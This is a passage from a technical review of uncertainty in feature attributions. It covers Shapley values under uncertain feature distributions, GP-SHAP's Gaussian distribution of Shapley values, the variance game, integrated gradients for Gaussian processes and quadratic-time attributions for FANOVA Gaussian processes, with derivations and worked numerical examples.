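where $p_x$ is the share of the population with $x = 1$, and likewise for the others. Let $p_x = p_y = 1/2$. If $p_z = 3/4$, then $z$ gets 0.25 and the other two features get 0.19 each. If $p_z = 1/4$, then $z$ gets only 0.08 and the others 0.15. The ranking flips although the classifier and the case are the same.

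If we know only a range for each probability, the possible distributions form a box. The Shapley value is linear in each probability separately, so its largest and smallest values occur at corners of the box. For example, with $p_x$ between 1/3 and 1/2, $p_y = 1$ and $p_z$ between 1/3 and 2/3, the attribution of $z$ lies between 5/36 and 8/27. A box for $n$ features has up to $2^n$ corners. Cifuentes and colleagues prove that deciding whether an attribution can exceed a given threshold is NP-complete even for decision trees. For a single known distribution of this kind, computing the Shapley values of a decision tree takes only polynomial time.

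They tried the method on a decision tree for California house prices with eight features, which gives 256 corners. For each feature, they estimated the probability from five subsamples of the data and set the range to the median estimate plus or minus one standard deviation. When each subsample held 0.4 percent of the data, the intervals for median income and proximity to the ocean overlapped for one of the cases they explained, and the order of the two features reversed at 4 of the corners. The interval for housing age also overlapped with those for longitude, latitude and population, but age ranked at least as high as each of them at every corner. As with the near-optimal models, comparing the attributions under the same distribution determined an ordering that the separate intervals did not.

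Even with larger subsamples of 12.8 percent, the full ranking still depended on the distribution in 10 of the 20 cases examined. These intervals are not confidence sets, because the box has no probability attached to it. They also don't show whether the tree is right. A larger sample of the population would narrow them even if the classifier were never retrained.

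## Exact distributions of Shapley values under a Gaussian process

The Shapley values of a Gaussian process have a closed-form distribution, so we can compute it without drawing functions and explaining them one at a time. Chau and colleagues call their method for doing this GP-SHAP. Intervals from posterior draws approach the GP-SHAP intervals as the number of draws grows. The main weakness of both kinds of interval is that the stated probability is only right if the prior is right. "Exact" describes only the calculation, which still needs an estimate of the feature distribution.

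### Games with random payoffs

In a stochastic game, the payoff $\nu(S)$ of each coalition $S$ is a random variable. Chau and colleagues look for a rule that gives each player a random share $\phi_i(\nu)$ and satisfies the axioms of symmetry, linearity and efficiency. The first two carry over from ordinary games. Efficiency requires the shares of the players in any carrier to add up to the carrier's payoff. A carrier is a set of players such that no player outside it affects any coalition's payoff.

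The usual fourth axiom, that a player who adds nothing receives zero, follows from efficiency. If $N$ is a carrier and $i$ is outside it, then $N \cup \{i\}$ is also a carrier with the same payoff, so $i$ receives zero.

These equalities hold between random variables, not just between their expected values. For each function drawn from the posterior, the attributions must add up to its prediction minus the payoff of the empty coalition. For a GP, that payoff is the average prediction $\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$, which is itself random. One therefore has to subtract this random average from the payoffs, not its expected value. Otherwise, uncertainty about the general level of rents enters the attributions.

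Only one rule satisfies the axioms, and it is the ordinary Shapley formula with random payoffs in place of numbers. The proof starts with a very simple game. Choose a set $R$ of players and a random amount $C$, and pay $C$ to every coalition that contains all of $R$ and nothing to the others. By symmetry the members of $R$ have equal shares, and by efficiency those shares add up to $C$, so each member gets $C/|R|$. Every game is a sum of such simple games, one for each non-empty $R$, with amounts

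$$C_R = \sum_{T \subseteq R} (-1)^{|R|-|T|}\,\nu(T).$$

By linearity, player $i$ must then receive $C_R/|R|$ from every $R$ that contains $i$. With two players, the amounts $C_R$ are $\nu(1)$, $\nu(2)$ and $\nu(12)-\nu(1)-\nu(2)$. Player 1 gets all of the first and half of the third, for a total of $\tfrac12(\nu(1)-\nu(2)+\nu(12))$, as in the first row of the Shapley operator.

This proof does not assume that the payoffs are Gaussian, so the theorem also applies to the payoffs of a Bayesian neural network. For such a network, however, the distribution of the Shapley values has no convenient formula.

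### Why a Gaussian process gives a Gaussian game

GP-SHAP uses the conditional game, $\nu(x,S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. If $f$ has posterior mean $\tilde m$ and posterior covariance $\tilde k$, the payoffs are jointly Gaussian with

$$m_\nu(x,S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\tilde m(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr],$$

$$k_\nu\bigl((x,S),(x',S')\bigr) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\tilde k(X,X') \mid X_S = x_S,\; X'_{S'} = x'_{S'}\bigr],$$

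where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the feature distribution. For example, take the payoff for knowing only a flat's area and the payoff for knowing only its number of rooms. Their covariance is the average posterior covariance between a random flat with that area and an independent random flat with that number of rooms.

The argument that such averages stay Gaussian comes from Chau, Bouabid and Sejdinovic (2021), in *Deconditional Downscaling with Gaussian Processes*, a paper about recovering fine detail from coarse climate data. Their proof needs the averages of $|\tilde m(X)|$ and $\sqrt{\tilde k(X,X)}$ to be finite. The squared exponential kernel always meets the condition on the covariance, because its prior variance is 1 everywhere and data can only reduce it. For a GP with mean zero the argument runs as follows:

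1. Each payoff $g$ has finite variance, because the covariance of two function values is never larger than the product of their standard deviations.
2. Let $H$ contain all finite weighted sums of function values, together with their limits in mean square. Finite sums of jointly Gaussian variables are Gaussian, and so are the limits, so everything in $H$ is Gaussian.
3. Take any random variable $T$ with finite variance that satisfies $\mathbb{E}[T f(x)] = 0$ for every $x$. Swapping the order of the two averages gives $\mathbb{E}[Tg] = 0$ as well. So $g$ is orthogonal to everything that is orthogonal to $H$, and must itself lie in $H$.

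Weighted sums of payoffs also lie in $H$, so the payoffs are jointly Gaussian. A non-zero mean only shifts them. The Shapley values are $A\mathbf{v}$, where $\mathbf{v}$ holds the payoffs of one input, so they are also jointly Gaussian, with mean $A\,\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{v}]$ and covariance $A\,\mathbb{V}[\mathbf{v}]\,A^\top$. The mean is the ordinary Shapley value of the posterior mean function, so GP-SHAP keeps the usual explanation of a GP and adds a covariance matrix.

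That covariance also extends across inputs. Suppose one flat's area is 1 standard deviation above average and another's is 1.5, and the rent model has a coefficient of 200 ± 98 euros for area. In the marginal game, the attributions for area are 200 ± 98 and 300 ± 147 euros. These intervals overlap widely, but both attributions depend on the same coefficient, so their difference is 100 ± 49 euros, and area clearly adds more to the rent of the larger flat. Chau and colleagues also apply the construction to a prior instead of a posterior, which gives a GP prior over explanations.

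To measure a feature's importance over a whole dataset, Chau and colleagues average the absolute values of its random attributions, each of which follows a folded Gaussian distribution. They prefer this to the absolute value of the mean because it takes the uncertainty into account. However, readers could easily misinterpret the result. An attribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 50 euros has an expected absolute value of about 40 euros, so a feature can rank as important merely because its attributions are uncertain.

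### Estimating the payoffs

The formulas for $m_\nu$ and $k_\nu$ require the distribution of the unknown features given the known ones, for every coalition. GP-SHAP avoids modelling these distributions by using conditional mean embeddings. An embedding represents a distribution by the average of the kernel function $k(\cdot,X)$ under it, which is enough to compute the average of any function built from that kernel. In practice, the estimate is a set of weights on the $n$ training inputs:

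$$\mathbf{b}(x,S) = (K_{X_S X_S} + \lambda I)^{-1}\, k_S(X_S, x_S).$$

Here $k_S$ compares inputs on the features in $S$ only, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that stabilises the inversion. The estimated payoff and covariance are

$$\hat m_\nu(x,S) = \mathbf{b}(x,S)^\top \tilde m(X), \qquad \hat k_\nu\bigl((x,S),(x',S')\bigr) = \mathbf{b}(x,S)^\top \tilde K_{XX}\, \mathbf{b}(x',S'),$$

where $\tilde m(X)$ and $\tilde K_{XX}$ hold the posterior means and covariances at the training inputs. This amounts to a kernel ridge regression of the model's own predictions on the features in $S$. If only the area is known, flats of similar area get most of the weight.

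The estimate has a defect that matters for the width of the band. When every feature is known, nothing remains to average over, and the payoff should simply be the prediction, with variance $\tilde k(x,x)$. The estimated variance is smaller. As $\lambda$ tends to zero, the shortfall is

$$k(x,x) - k(x,X)\,K_{XX}^{-1}\,k(X,x),$$

which is the variance that would remain if the training outputs had no noise. This is small close to the data and large far away. Take the earlier GP with one observation at $x=0$ and noise variance 0.25. Three units from the observation, the true posterior standard deviation is 1.00, but the estimate gives at most 0.005. The weights in $\mathbf{b}$ fade to zero there, and the estimated uncertainty fades with them. For the full coalition the remedy is easy, because the GP's own mean and covariance are available. The same loss can affect any coalition whose known features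 have values unlike those in the training data, and there no such shortcut exists.

The amount of computation grows with the number of coalitions. With 20 features there are about a million coalitions, and the covariance matrix of their payoffs has about $10^{12}$ entries, but GP-SHAP doesn't have to build it. If $\tilde K_{XX} = LL^\top$ and the columns of $B$ are the weight vectors of all the coalitions, the covariance of the Shapley values is $RR^\top$, where $R = AB^\top L$ has one row per feature and one column per training input. Computing $R$ takes one pass over the coalitions instead of a pass over all pairs of them.

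Each coalition still needs its own $\mathbf{b}$, which requires solving a system of $n$ equations and takes on the order of $n^3$ operations if done directly. Chau and colleagues speed this up with an iterative solver and a sparse GP, which summarises the training set by a smaller number of inducing points, 200 in their experiments. Each system is then faster to solve, but there are still $2^d$ of them. With more than a modest number of features, one has to sample coalitions, and a variant called BayesGP-SHAP adds a term for the resulting error. *ShapleyOG* (2026) fits a GP to the payoffs of the sampled coalitions and applies the same matrix $A$ to it. For GPs built as sums of separate effects and interactions, *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues, 2025) changes the cooperative game and reduces the time from exponential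 to quadratic in the number of features.

### A certain sum of two uncertain attributions

*Regression*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Rasmussen and Williams, explains that a linear model with Gaussian coefficients is a GP. With two features, the model is small enough to work out in full. Suppose the coefficients each have posterior variance 1, their covariance is −0.9, and the input lies one unit above the mean in both features. This posterior could come from 100 observations with noise variance 19, a correlation of 0.9 between the features and a nearly flat prior.

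In the marginal game, measured from the average prediction, knowing feature 1 is worth $\beta_1$, knowing feature 2 is worth $\beta_2$, and knowing both is worth $\beta_1+\beta_2$. In that order, the payoffs and the Shapley operator are

$$\mathbb{V}[\mathbf{v}] = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 & 0.1 \\ -0.9 & 1 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \frac12\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

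and multiplying out gives

$$A\,\mathbb{V}[\mathbf{v}]\,A^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each attribution has variance 1. Their sum, which is the prediction measured from its average, has variance $1 + 1 - 1.8 = 0.2$.

In the variance game, where the payoffs are variances, each feature alone is worth 1 and the two together are worth 0.2. A feature adds 1 if it joins first and −0.8 if it joins second, so each Shapley value is their average, 0.1. Reading this as the variance of the attribution would give a standard deviation of 0.32 instead of 1 and an interval less than a third of the correct width.

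The reason is visible in the general formula that Chau and colleagues derive. Let $\Delta_i(S) = \nu(S \cup \{i\}) - \nu(S)$ be what feature $i$ adds to coalition $S$, and let $c_S$ be the Shapley weight. Then

$$\mathbb{V}[\phi_i] = \sum_{S}\sum_{S'} c_S\, c_{S'}\, \mathrm{Cov}\bigl(\Delta_i(S), \Delta_i(S')\bigr),$$

whereas the variance game averages the differences $\mathbb{V}[\nu(S \cup \{i\})] - \mathbb{V}[\nu(S)]$. Even if all payoffs were independent, the variances of $\nu(S \cup \{i\})$ and $\nu(S)$ would add in the first expression and be subtracted in the second.

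*Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* (Colini-Baldeschi, Scarsini and Vaccari, 2016) proves that, for additive payoffs like these, a player's Shapley value in the variance game is the covariance between that player's contribution and the total, which here is $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$. The variance game therefore gives the row sums of the attributions' covariance matrix, while the variance of each attribution is on the diagonal. The two are equal when the contributions are uncorrelated.

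The theorem was meant for investment portfolios, where it makes sense for an asset that offsets the risk of the others to receive a smaller share, or even a negative one. In one example from Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues, the first asset has variance 1 and the second always moves by −2 times the first. The shares are −1 and 2, and the first cannot be a variance because it is negative. They also show that every share is zero when the total has no variance. If the covariance in the linear model were −1 instead of −0.9, the prediction would be known exactly and the variance game would give both features zero, although each attribution would still have variance 1.

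### The ellipse and the two intervals

Separate 95 percent intervals extend 1.96 to either side of each mean and together form a square. The joint distribution gives a better-shaped set, the ellipse

$$(\boldsymbol\phi - \boldsymbol\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\boldsymbol\phi - \boldsymbol\mu) \le 5.99,$$

where $\boldsymbol\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the attributions and 5.99 is the 95 percent point of the chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. To draw it, put feature 1 on the horizontal axis and feature 2 on the vertical. The long axis slopes downwards at 45 degrees and ends at $(2.39, -2.39)$ and $(-2.39, 2.39)$ from the centre. The short axis slopes upwards and ends at $(0.55, 0.55)$ and $(-0.55, -0.55)$. The result is a thin ellipse that pokes out of two corners of the square and comes nowhere near the other two.

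| Set | Area | Joint probability | Range of the sum | Range of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two 95% intervals | 15.4 | 93% | ± 3.92 | ± 3.92 |
| Two 97.5% intervals | 20.1 | over 95% | ± 4.48 | ± 4.48 |
| 95% ellipse | 8.2 | 95% | ± 1.09 | ± 4.77 |

At the square's upper right corner, both attributions are 1.96 above their means, which would put their sum almost nine standard deviations from its mean. Two separate bars don't show that this combination is practically impossible. At the upper left and lower right corners, one attribution is high and the other low. These attributions tend to err in this way, and the ellipse allows for larger errors in that direction than the square does. The bars therefore overstate the uncertainty about the features' combined effect and slightly understate the uncertainty about which feature matters more.

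The ellipse covers every weighted sum of the attributions simultaneously, so its interval for a single feature is wider, ± 2.45 instead of ± 1.96. With ten features, the corresponding ellipsoid extends 4.28 standard deviations along each feature, while ten intervals with a union bound need only 2.81. An ellipsoid is better for readers who will compare and add up attributions, and intervals are better for those who look at one feature at a time. If the question is fixed in advance, such as whether feature 1 contributes more than feature 2, a single interval for the difference is enough. The difference has variance $1+1+1.8 = 3.8$, so its 95 percent interval is ± 3.82.

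### What the band leaves out

In GP-SHAP, the width of the Shapley values' distribution comes only from the posterior covariance of $f$. The method treats the feature distribution, the kernel and the kernel's settings as known.

In the rent model, including uncertainty about the feature distribution would widen the interval for the area attribution from ± 98 to about ± 115 euros. In the marginal game, this attribution is the coefficient times the distance from the average area. The same sample of about 44 flats determines both the coefficients and this average, which has a standard error of 0.15 standard deviations. At 200 euros per standard deviation, that is a standard error of 30 euros in the attribution.

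In the conditional game, a correlation of $\rho$ between area and rooms gives area the attribution $\beta_1 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}(\beta_2-\beta_1)$. With $\rho = 0.8$ this is 160 ± 36 euros. The interval is much narrower than in the marginal game because the conditional game divides the effects of correlated features more evenly, and the data determine the sum of those effects well. An error of one standard error in $\rho$, about 0.05, moves the attribution by less than 3 euros. But this calculation assumes a linear relation between two features, and a kernel estimate for a coalition of eight features is based on far fewer comparable flats.

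Mohammadi and colleagues criticise GP-SHAP for this estimation error and avoid it by using a different game. In their 2021 paper, Chau and colleagues leave the same problem open for their own posterior, which also relies on estimated averages, and warn of problems if the distribution shifts between datasets. Cifuentes and colleagues address this gap by computing sets for an unknown feature distribution, but they hold the model fixed.

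A wrong kernel can do more damage. Hadji and Szábo (2019), in *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors*, study a slightly modified squared exponential kernel, with the length scale chosen by maximising the marginal likelihood (the probability of the data under the prior). For a large class of functions, which they call self-similar, the probability that the 95 percent credible ball around the posterior mean contains the true function tends to zero as the number of observations $n$ grows. This holds even if one enlarges the ball by a factor that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{\log n}$.

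The squared exponential prior is too smooth for self-similar functions. When such a function is split into waves, their size falls as a power of their frequency, as is typical of functions with kinks. Under the prior, it falls exponentially. The prior therefore gives almost no weight to fine structure, and the credible ball shrinks faster than any estimator can approach the true function. Hadji and Szábo prove that enlarging the ball by a constant is enough for very smooth functions, whose waves do shrink exponentially.

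This theorem concerns the whole function in an idealised model. Attributions might be less affected, because averaging over features smooths out some of the fine structure that the prior misrepresents. But the full coalition's payoff is a single function value, with no averaging. GP-SHAP's experiments all use the squared exponential kernel with length scales learned from the data, so the warning applies to them fairly directly.

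*Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) describes two ways to improve the calibration of a GP's predictions, both based on the errors it makes when predicting training points left out of the fit. One uses the standardised errors to build a new predictive distribution by conformal methods, and the other keeps the posterior mean but fits a more flexible error distribution. Both improve calibration on test functions without losing accuracy. Neither can be applied directly to attributions, because their errors can't be observed.

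Fixing the kernel's settings leaves out a further source of variance. In the GP with one observation, $y=2$ at $x=0$, suppose that length scales of 0.5 and 2 are equally plausible beforehand. They remain so afterwards, because a single observation contains no information about the length scale. One unit away, the shorter scale predicts 0.22 with standard deviation 0.99, and the longer one predicts 1.41 with standard deviation 0.61. A program that uses only the longer scale reports 1.41 ± 1.20. Averaging over both gives a mean of 0.81 and a standard deviation of 1.02, two thirds larger than the longer scale's, partly because the two predicted means differ. With plenty of data this difference usually shrinks, but averaging over the settings does not correct for a kernel of the wrong type.

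### Width depends on where the data lie

In GP regression with fixed settings, the posterior covariance does not depend on the observed outputs, and neither does the width of the attribution band. The estimated covariance of the Shapley values, $AB^\top \tilde K_{XX} BA^\top$, depends only on the inputs, the kernel and the noise level, so one can compute the width before observing any labels. The same holds for the exact covariance. *Upgrading from Gaussian Processes to Student's-T Processes* (Tracey, 2018) lists this independence from the outputs as one of the two main drawbacks of GPs.

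Randomly shuffling the rents among the flats in the training set removes any real relationship between rent and area or rooms. If the settings stay fixed, the attributions move towards zero but the intervals keep exactly the same widths, so a narrow interval doesn't show that the model fits.

Estimating the noise level from the data restores some of this information. In the rent model, the noise has a standard deviation of 200 euros. After shuffling, all the variation in rents looks like noise, so the estimate rises to about 350 euros and the interval for area widens from ± 98 to about ± 170. But the labels affect the intervals' widths only through a few settings that are the same for all inputs. If the model fits most flats well but fails on large ones, the estimated noise level reflects the average error, and the intervals for large flats remain too narrow.

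Replacing the GP by a Student-t process gives the labels a more direct influence. Shah, Wilson and Ghahramani (2014), in *Student-t Processes as Alternatives to Gaussian Processes*, show that its predictive covariance is the GP's multiplied by

$$\frac{\nu + \beta - 2}{\nu + n - 2}, \qquad \beta = \mathbf{y}^\top K^{-1} \mathbf{y}.$$

In this formula $\nu$ controls how heavy the tails are and is not a payoff, $K$ includes the noise, and the prior mean is zero. If the outputs vary as much as the prior implies, $\beta$ is about $n$ and the factor is about 1. With $\nu=5$, 100 observations and outputs that vary twice as much as the prior implies, $\beta$ is 400, the factor is 3.9, and the intervals double in width. Linear maps preserve the Student-t form, so the Shapley operator can be applied here too. But the factor is the same for all inputs, so the band still cannot show where the model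 fits badly.

The width of the band measures how well the training inputs can separate the features' effects, assuming the model is right. In the two-feature example with 100 observations, adding one more observation at $(1,1)$, a typical combination, reduces the variance of each attribution from 1 to 0.9995. Adding one at $(1,-1)$ instead reduces it to 0.84. These reductions don't depend on the new observation's output, so they can be computed before the output is known. This makes the band useful for deciding which data to collect next.

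Chau and colleagues tested whether the band widens with distance from the training data, using records of 442 diabetes patients. They trained a GP on the men only, then explained its predictions for the men and for the women. The average standard deviation of the attributions was larger for the women and grew further when they multiplied the women's feature values by two and by three, so the estimated band still widened as it should at these distances.

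The exception was the feature for sex, whose attributions had a standard deviation close to zero throughout. Chau and colleagues explain that sex is constant within each group and therefore contributes nothing. This is correct for a game played within one group, where learning a patient's sex adds no information. But a model trained only on men cannot show how sex affects the disease, so the narrow interval does not mean that sex makes no difference.

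## Exact distributions for integrated gradients and additive Gaussian processes

GP-SHAP has to estimate an average over the unknown features for every coalition, and this estimate can make the band too narrow where data are scarce. Integrated gradients, a different attribution method, avoids the estimate because it needs only the model's derivatives. Additive GPs avoid it while keeping the Shapley value, because they build the model from pieces that supply the coalition payoffs directly.

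### Attributions from derivatives

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and co-workers proposed in 2017, compares the prediction at an input $x$ with the prediction at a reference input $\tilde x$, the baseline. It follows the straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the derivative of the model with respect to feature $i$ along the way, and multiplies by the distance covered in that feature:

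$$\phi_i(x) = (x_i-\tilde x_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(\tilde x + t(x-\tilde x)\bigr)\,dt.$$

The attributions add up to $f(x) - f(\tilde x)$. In the rent model, the derivatives are 200 and 100 everywhere, so with the average flat as the baseline, the attributions are again 200 and 100.

For the curved function $f(x) = x_1^2 + 2x_2 - x_1x_2$, with input $(1,1)$ and baseline $(0,0)$, the derivatives at the point $(t,t)$ on the line between them are $t$ and $2-t$. Their averages along the line are 0.5 and 1.5, which add up to $f(1,1) = 2$. A Shapley game that switches features from their baseline values to their observed ones gives the same result. The two methods differ on a term like $x_1x_2^2$, which the Shapley game divides equally, while integrated gradients gives one third to $x_1$ and two thirds to $x_2$. *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Butler, Feng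 and Djurić, 2024) lists seven axioms, including linearity, and integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies all of them for continuously differentiable models.

### Why the attribution is a GP

The formula applies four linear operations to $f$: differentiation, restriction to the line, integration, and multiplication by a constant. A derivative is a limit of difference quotients and an integral is a limit of sums. For a GP, these quotients and sums are Gaussian because each is a linear combination of finitely many function values. Butler, Feng and Djurić then use the fact that mean-square limits of Gaussian variables are Gaussian. The argument holds if the GP's mean has continuous first derivatives and its kernel has continuous second derivatives, as the squared exponential kernel does.

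Let $z_t = \tilde x + t(x-\tilde x)$ be the points on the line and $u_i = x_i-\tilde x_i$ the distance covered in feature $i$, with $z_t'$ and $u_i'$ for a second input $x'$. If $f$ has mean $m$ and covariance $k$, the attribution of feature $i$ is a GP with

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi_i(x)] = u_i\int_0^1 \partial_i m(z_t)\,dt,$$

$$\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(\phi_i(x),\phi_i(x')\bigr) = u_i\,u_i'\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \partial_i\,\partial_i'\,k(z_s,z_t')\,ds\,dt.$$

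Here $\partial_i$ and $\partial_i'$ are the derivatives with respect to feature $i$ of the first and second inputs, respectively. For a trained model, $m$ and $k$ are the posterior mean and covariance. The paper gives the covariance for one feature at a time, but the same argument gives the covariance between features $i$ and $j$, with $\partial_j'$ and $u_j'$ in place of $\partial_i'$ and $u_i'$.

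With only one feature, we can check the result by hand. The attribution must then equal $f(x)-f(\tilde x)$, whose variance is

$$k(x,x) + k(\tilde x,\tilde x) - 2k(x,\tilde x).$$

The double integral agrees, because integrating the mixed derivative over both variables leaves only the kernel's values at the endpoints. For the squared exponential kernel with unit variance and length scale, both expressions equal $2(1-e^{-u^2/2})$ before any data are observed, where $u$ is the distance from the baseline. Butler and colleagues also work out the integrals for this kernel with any number of features, and the resulting formula needs only exponentials and the error function. Their main formula passes the one-feature check, but an intermediate integral in their appendix has a plus where there should be a minus, which would give a negative variance.

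A baseline far from the training data widens the uncertainty band of every attribution, because the attribution includes the uncertainty about the function at the baseline. In the earlier GP with a single observation, $y=2$ at $x=0$, the attribution for the input $x=1$ with baseline $\tilde x=0$ has mean $-0.63$ and standard deviation 0.81. For the input $x=0$ with baseline $\tilde x=3$, where there are no data, the prediction has a standard deviation of only 0.45, but the attribution has one of 1.09.

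### Growth with distance

When $x_i = \tilde x_i$, the attribution of feature $i$ and its variance are both zero. For example, a flat with the average number of rooms gets an attribution of 0 ± 0 for rooms, even if the model's estimate of their effect is very uncertain.

Away from the baseline the variance generally grows. Butler and colleagues show this on 500 simulated points from $\sin(x_1)\sin(2x_2)$ plus noise, with the baseline at the origin and inputs along the diagonal. The squared exponential kernel itself explains much of this growth. With two features, unit length scales and an input at $(u,u)$, each attribution has prior variance

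$$\frac{\sqrt{\pi}}{2}\,u\,\mathrm{erf}(u).$$

At $u=10$ each attribution has a variance of 8.9, whereas the difference between the two predictions has a variance of only 2. The function can rise through feature 1 and fall through feature 2 many times along the line. These movements cancel in the sum but not in the separate attributions, whose correlation is $-0.89$. Separate error bars for distant inputs can therefore be very wide even where the prediction is fairly certain. The covariance between attributions matters here as much as it does for Shapley values.

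### Exact and approximate integrals

Before this closed form, the usual method was to approximate the integral by averaging the derivative at $L$ points. Seitz (2022) applied this to GPs in *Gradient-Based Explanations for Gaussian Process Regression and Classification Models*. The result is still Gaussian, since a finite sum of derivatives is Gaussian, but its mean and variance are slightly off. In the one-observation example, taking ten steps from 0 to 1 and using the derivative at the end of each gives a mean of $-0.677$ instead of $-0.630$, an error of 7.5 percent. The trapezoid rule, which averages the derivatives at the two ends of each step, gives $-0.628$.

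Butler and colleagues made this comparison on the simulated data and on a dataset of wine ratings with 11 chemical measurements. They plot the results but give no table of errors or running times. The approximations converged to the exact distribution as $L$ grew, more slowly for inputs far from the baseline and faster for features that the model hardly uses. The trapezoid rule was much more accurate than using the derivative at the end of each step. They also report good results for Simpson's rule, but the formula they print for it is the trapezoid rule with twice as many steps. The approximation takes $L$ derivatives for the mean and $L^2$ covariances between derivatives for the variance, while the closed form needs one evaluation for each.

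For large datasets, one can approximate a GP by a weighted sum of $M$ random sine and cosine waves, which also has closed-form attributions. On the wine data, these attributions often remained biased, although the bias seemed to shrink as $M$ increased. An uncertainty band that is exact for the approximate GP can therefore still be centred on the wrong value.

Classification is harder because a GP classifier passes its function through a non-linear step to obtain a probability. The attribution of that probability is no longer Gaussian, and Seitz has to approximate the integrals. The usual way to avoid this is to explain the latent score before the non-linear step.

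### A GP made of main effects and interactions

The functional ANOVA (FANOVA) GP writes the model as a sum of components, one for each set of features:

$$f(x) = f_\varnothing + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_{12}(x_1,x_2) + \dots$$

These components are ambiguous without further conditions, because adding a constant to $f_1$ and subtracting it from $f_2$ leaves $f$ unchanged. Each non-constant component must therefore average to zero over each of its own features. If the features are independent, this also makes the components orthogonal, meaning that the average product of any two is zero.

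The orthogonal additive kernel builds this condition into the prior. For a feature with density $p$, it replaces an ordinary kernel $k$ by

$$\tilde k(x,x') = k(x,x') - \frac{\int k(x,s)\,p(s)\,ds\;\int k(x',s)\,p(s)\,ds}{\iint k(s,t)\,p(s)\,p(t)\,ds\,dt}.$$

This is the formula for a posterior covariance, where the noise-free observation is that the function's average is zero. The kernel of an interaction is the product of its features' kernels, multiplied by a scale $\sigma_q^2$ that all interactions of $q$ features share.

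The condition affects the width of the bands. For a standard Gaussian feature and a squared exponential kernel with unit length scale,

$$\tilde k(x,x) = 1 - \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\,e^{-x^2/2}.$$

Before any data are included, the main effect has a standard deviation of 0.37 at the average and 0.94 two standard deviations away, so the prior accounts for some of the lower uncertainty near the average.

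Mohammadi and colleagues define the payoff of a coalition as the sum of all components that involve only its members:

$$\nu(S) = \sum_{T\subseteq S} f_T(x_T).$$

The proof that the stochastic Shapley value is unique split a game into simple games with random amounts $C_R$. Mohammadi and colleagues call the collection of these amounts the stochastic Möbius representation. Computing an amount normally requires the payoffs of all subsets of $R$, but here it is just the component $f_R(x_R)$. Each member of $R$ gets an equal share, so

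$$\phi_i = \sum_{T\ni i} \frac{f_T(x_T)}{|T|}.$$

### Two features worked out

With two features, the first attribution is

$$\phi_1 = f_1(x_1) + \tfrac12 f_{12}(x_1,x_2).$$

In *Explainable Attribution using Additive Gaussian Processes*, Lu, Boukouvalas and Hensman (2024) use the function $x_1^2 + 2x_2 - x_1x_2$ as a test, with independent features of mean zero and a first feature of variance 1. Its components are $f_\varnothing = 1$, $f_1 = x_1^2-1$, $f_2 = 2x_2$ and $f_{12} = -x_1x_2$. At $(1,1)$ the attributions are $-0.5$ and $1.5$, which add up to 1, the difference between the prediction and the average. Lu and colleagues mainly use the decomposition to explain why a prediction changed between two inputs, replacing each component by its change. From $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ the shares are 0.5 and 1.5, the same as for integrated gradients.

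The variance of the first attribution is

$$\mathbb{V}[\phi_1] = \mathbb{V}[f_1] + \tfrac14\mathbb{V}[f_{12}] + \mathrm{Cov}(f_1,f_{12}).$$

Under the prior the components are independent and the last term is zero. Under the posterior it is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(f_1,f_{12}) = -k_1(x,X)\,(K_{XX}+\sigma^2I)^{-1}\,k_{12}(X,x),$$

where $k_1$ and $k_{12}$ are the kernels of the two components, with their scales. The data contain only the sum of the components, so an overestimate of one tends to go with an underestimate of another.

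For example, suppose that $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_{12}$ each have prior variance 1 at some input, the constant is known, and there is one observation at that input with noise variance 1. The observation has variance $3+1=4$. Each component then has posterior variance $1-\tfrac14 = 0.75$, and each pair has covariance $-0.25$. The variance of $\phi_1$ is $0.75 + 0.1875 - 0.25 = 0.69$. Without the covariance term it would be 0.94, and the interval would be 17 percent too wide. The two attributions have covariance $-0.31$, so their sum has variance 0.75, matching the posterior variance of the prediction.

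Mohammadi and colleagues estimate the probability that $|\phi_1| \ge |\phi_2|$ by taking 1,000 draws from the joint distribution of the attributions. Standard software can also compute this probability without sampling, because the condition holds exactly when the two Gaussian variables $\phi_1-\phi_2$ and $\phi_1+\phi_2$ do not have opposite signs.

### From exponential to quadratic time

The sum for $\phi_i$ still runs over $2^{d-1}$ sets. It simplifies because each interaction kernel is a product and its weight depends only on the number of features. One therefore needs, for each size $q$, the sum of all products of $q$ different kernel values. These sums are the coefficients of a polynomial. For the values 2, 3 and 4,

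$$(1+2t)(1+3t)(1+4t) = 1 + 9t + 26t^2 + 24t^3,$$

where 26 is $2\cdot3+2\cdot4+3\cdot4$. Multiplying in one factor at a time takes about $d^2/2$ steps for $d$ features. For feature $i$, the calculation is:

1. Compute the kernel values between the input and all training points, separately for each feature.
2. Build the polynomial from every feature except $i$.
3. Multiply the coefficient for $q$ other features by $\sigma_{q+1}^2/(q+1)$, add the results, and multiply by the kernel values of feature $i$. This gives a vector $\boldsymbol\ell_i$ with one entry per training point.
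4. The mean attribution is $\boldsymbol\ell_i^\top(K_{XX}+\sigma^2I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}$.
5. For the variance, repeat steps 2 and 3 with the kernel values of the input with itself and weights $\sigma_{q+1}^2/(q+1)^2$, then subtract $\boldsymbol\ell_i^\top(K_{XX}+\sigma^2I)^{-1}\boldsymbol\ell_i$.

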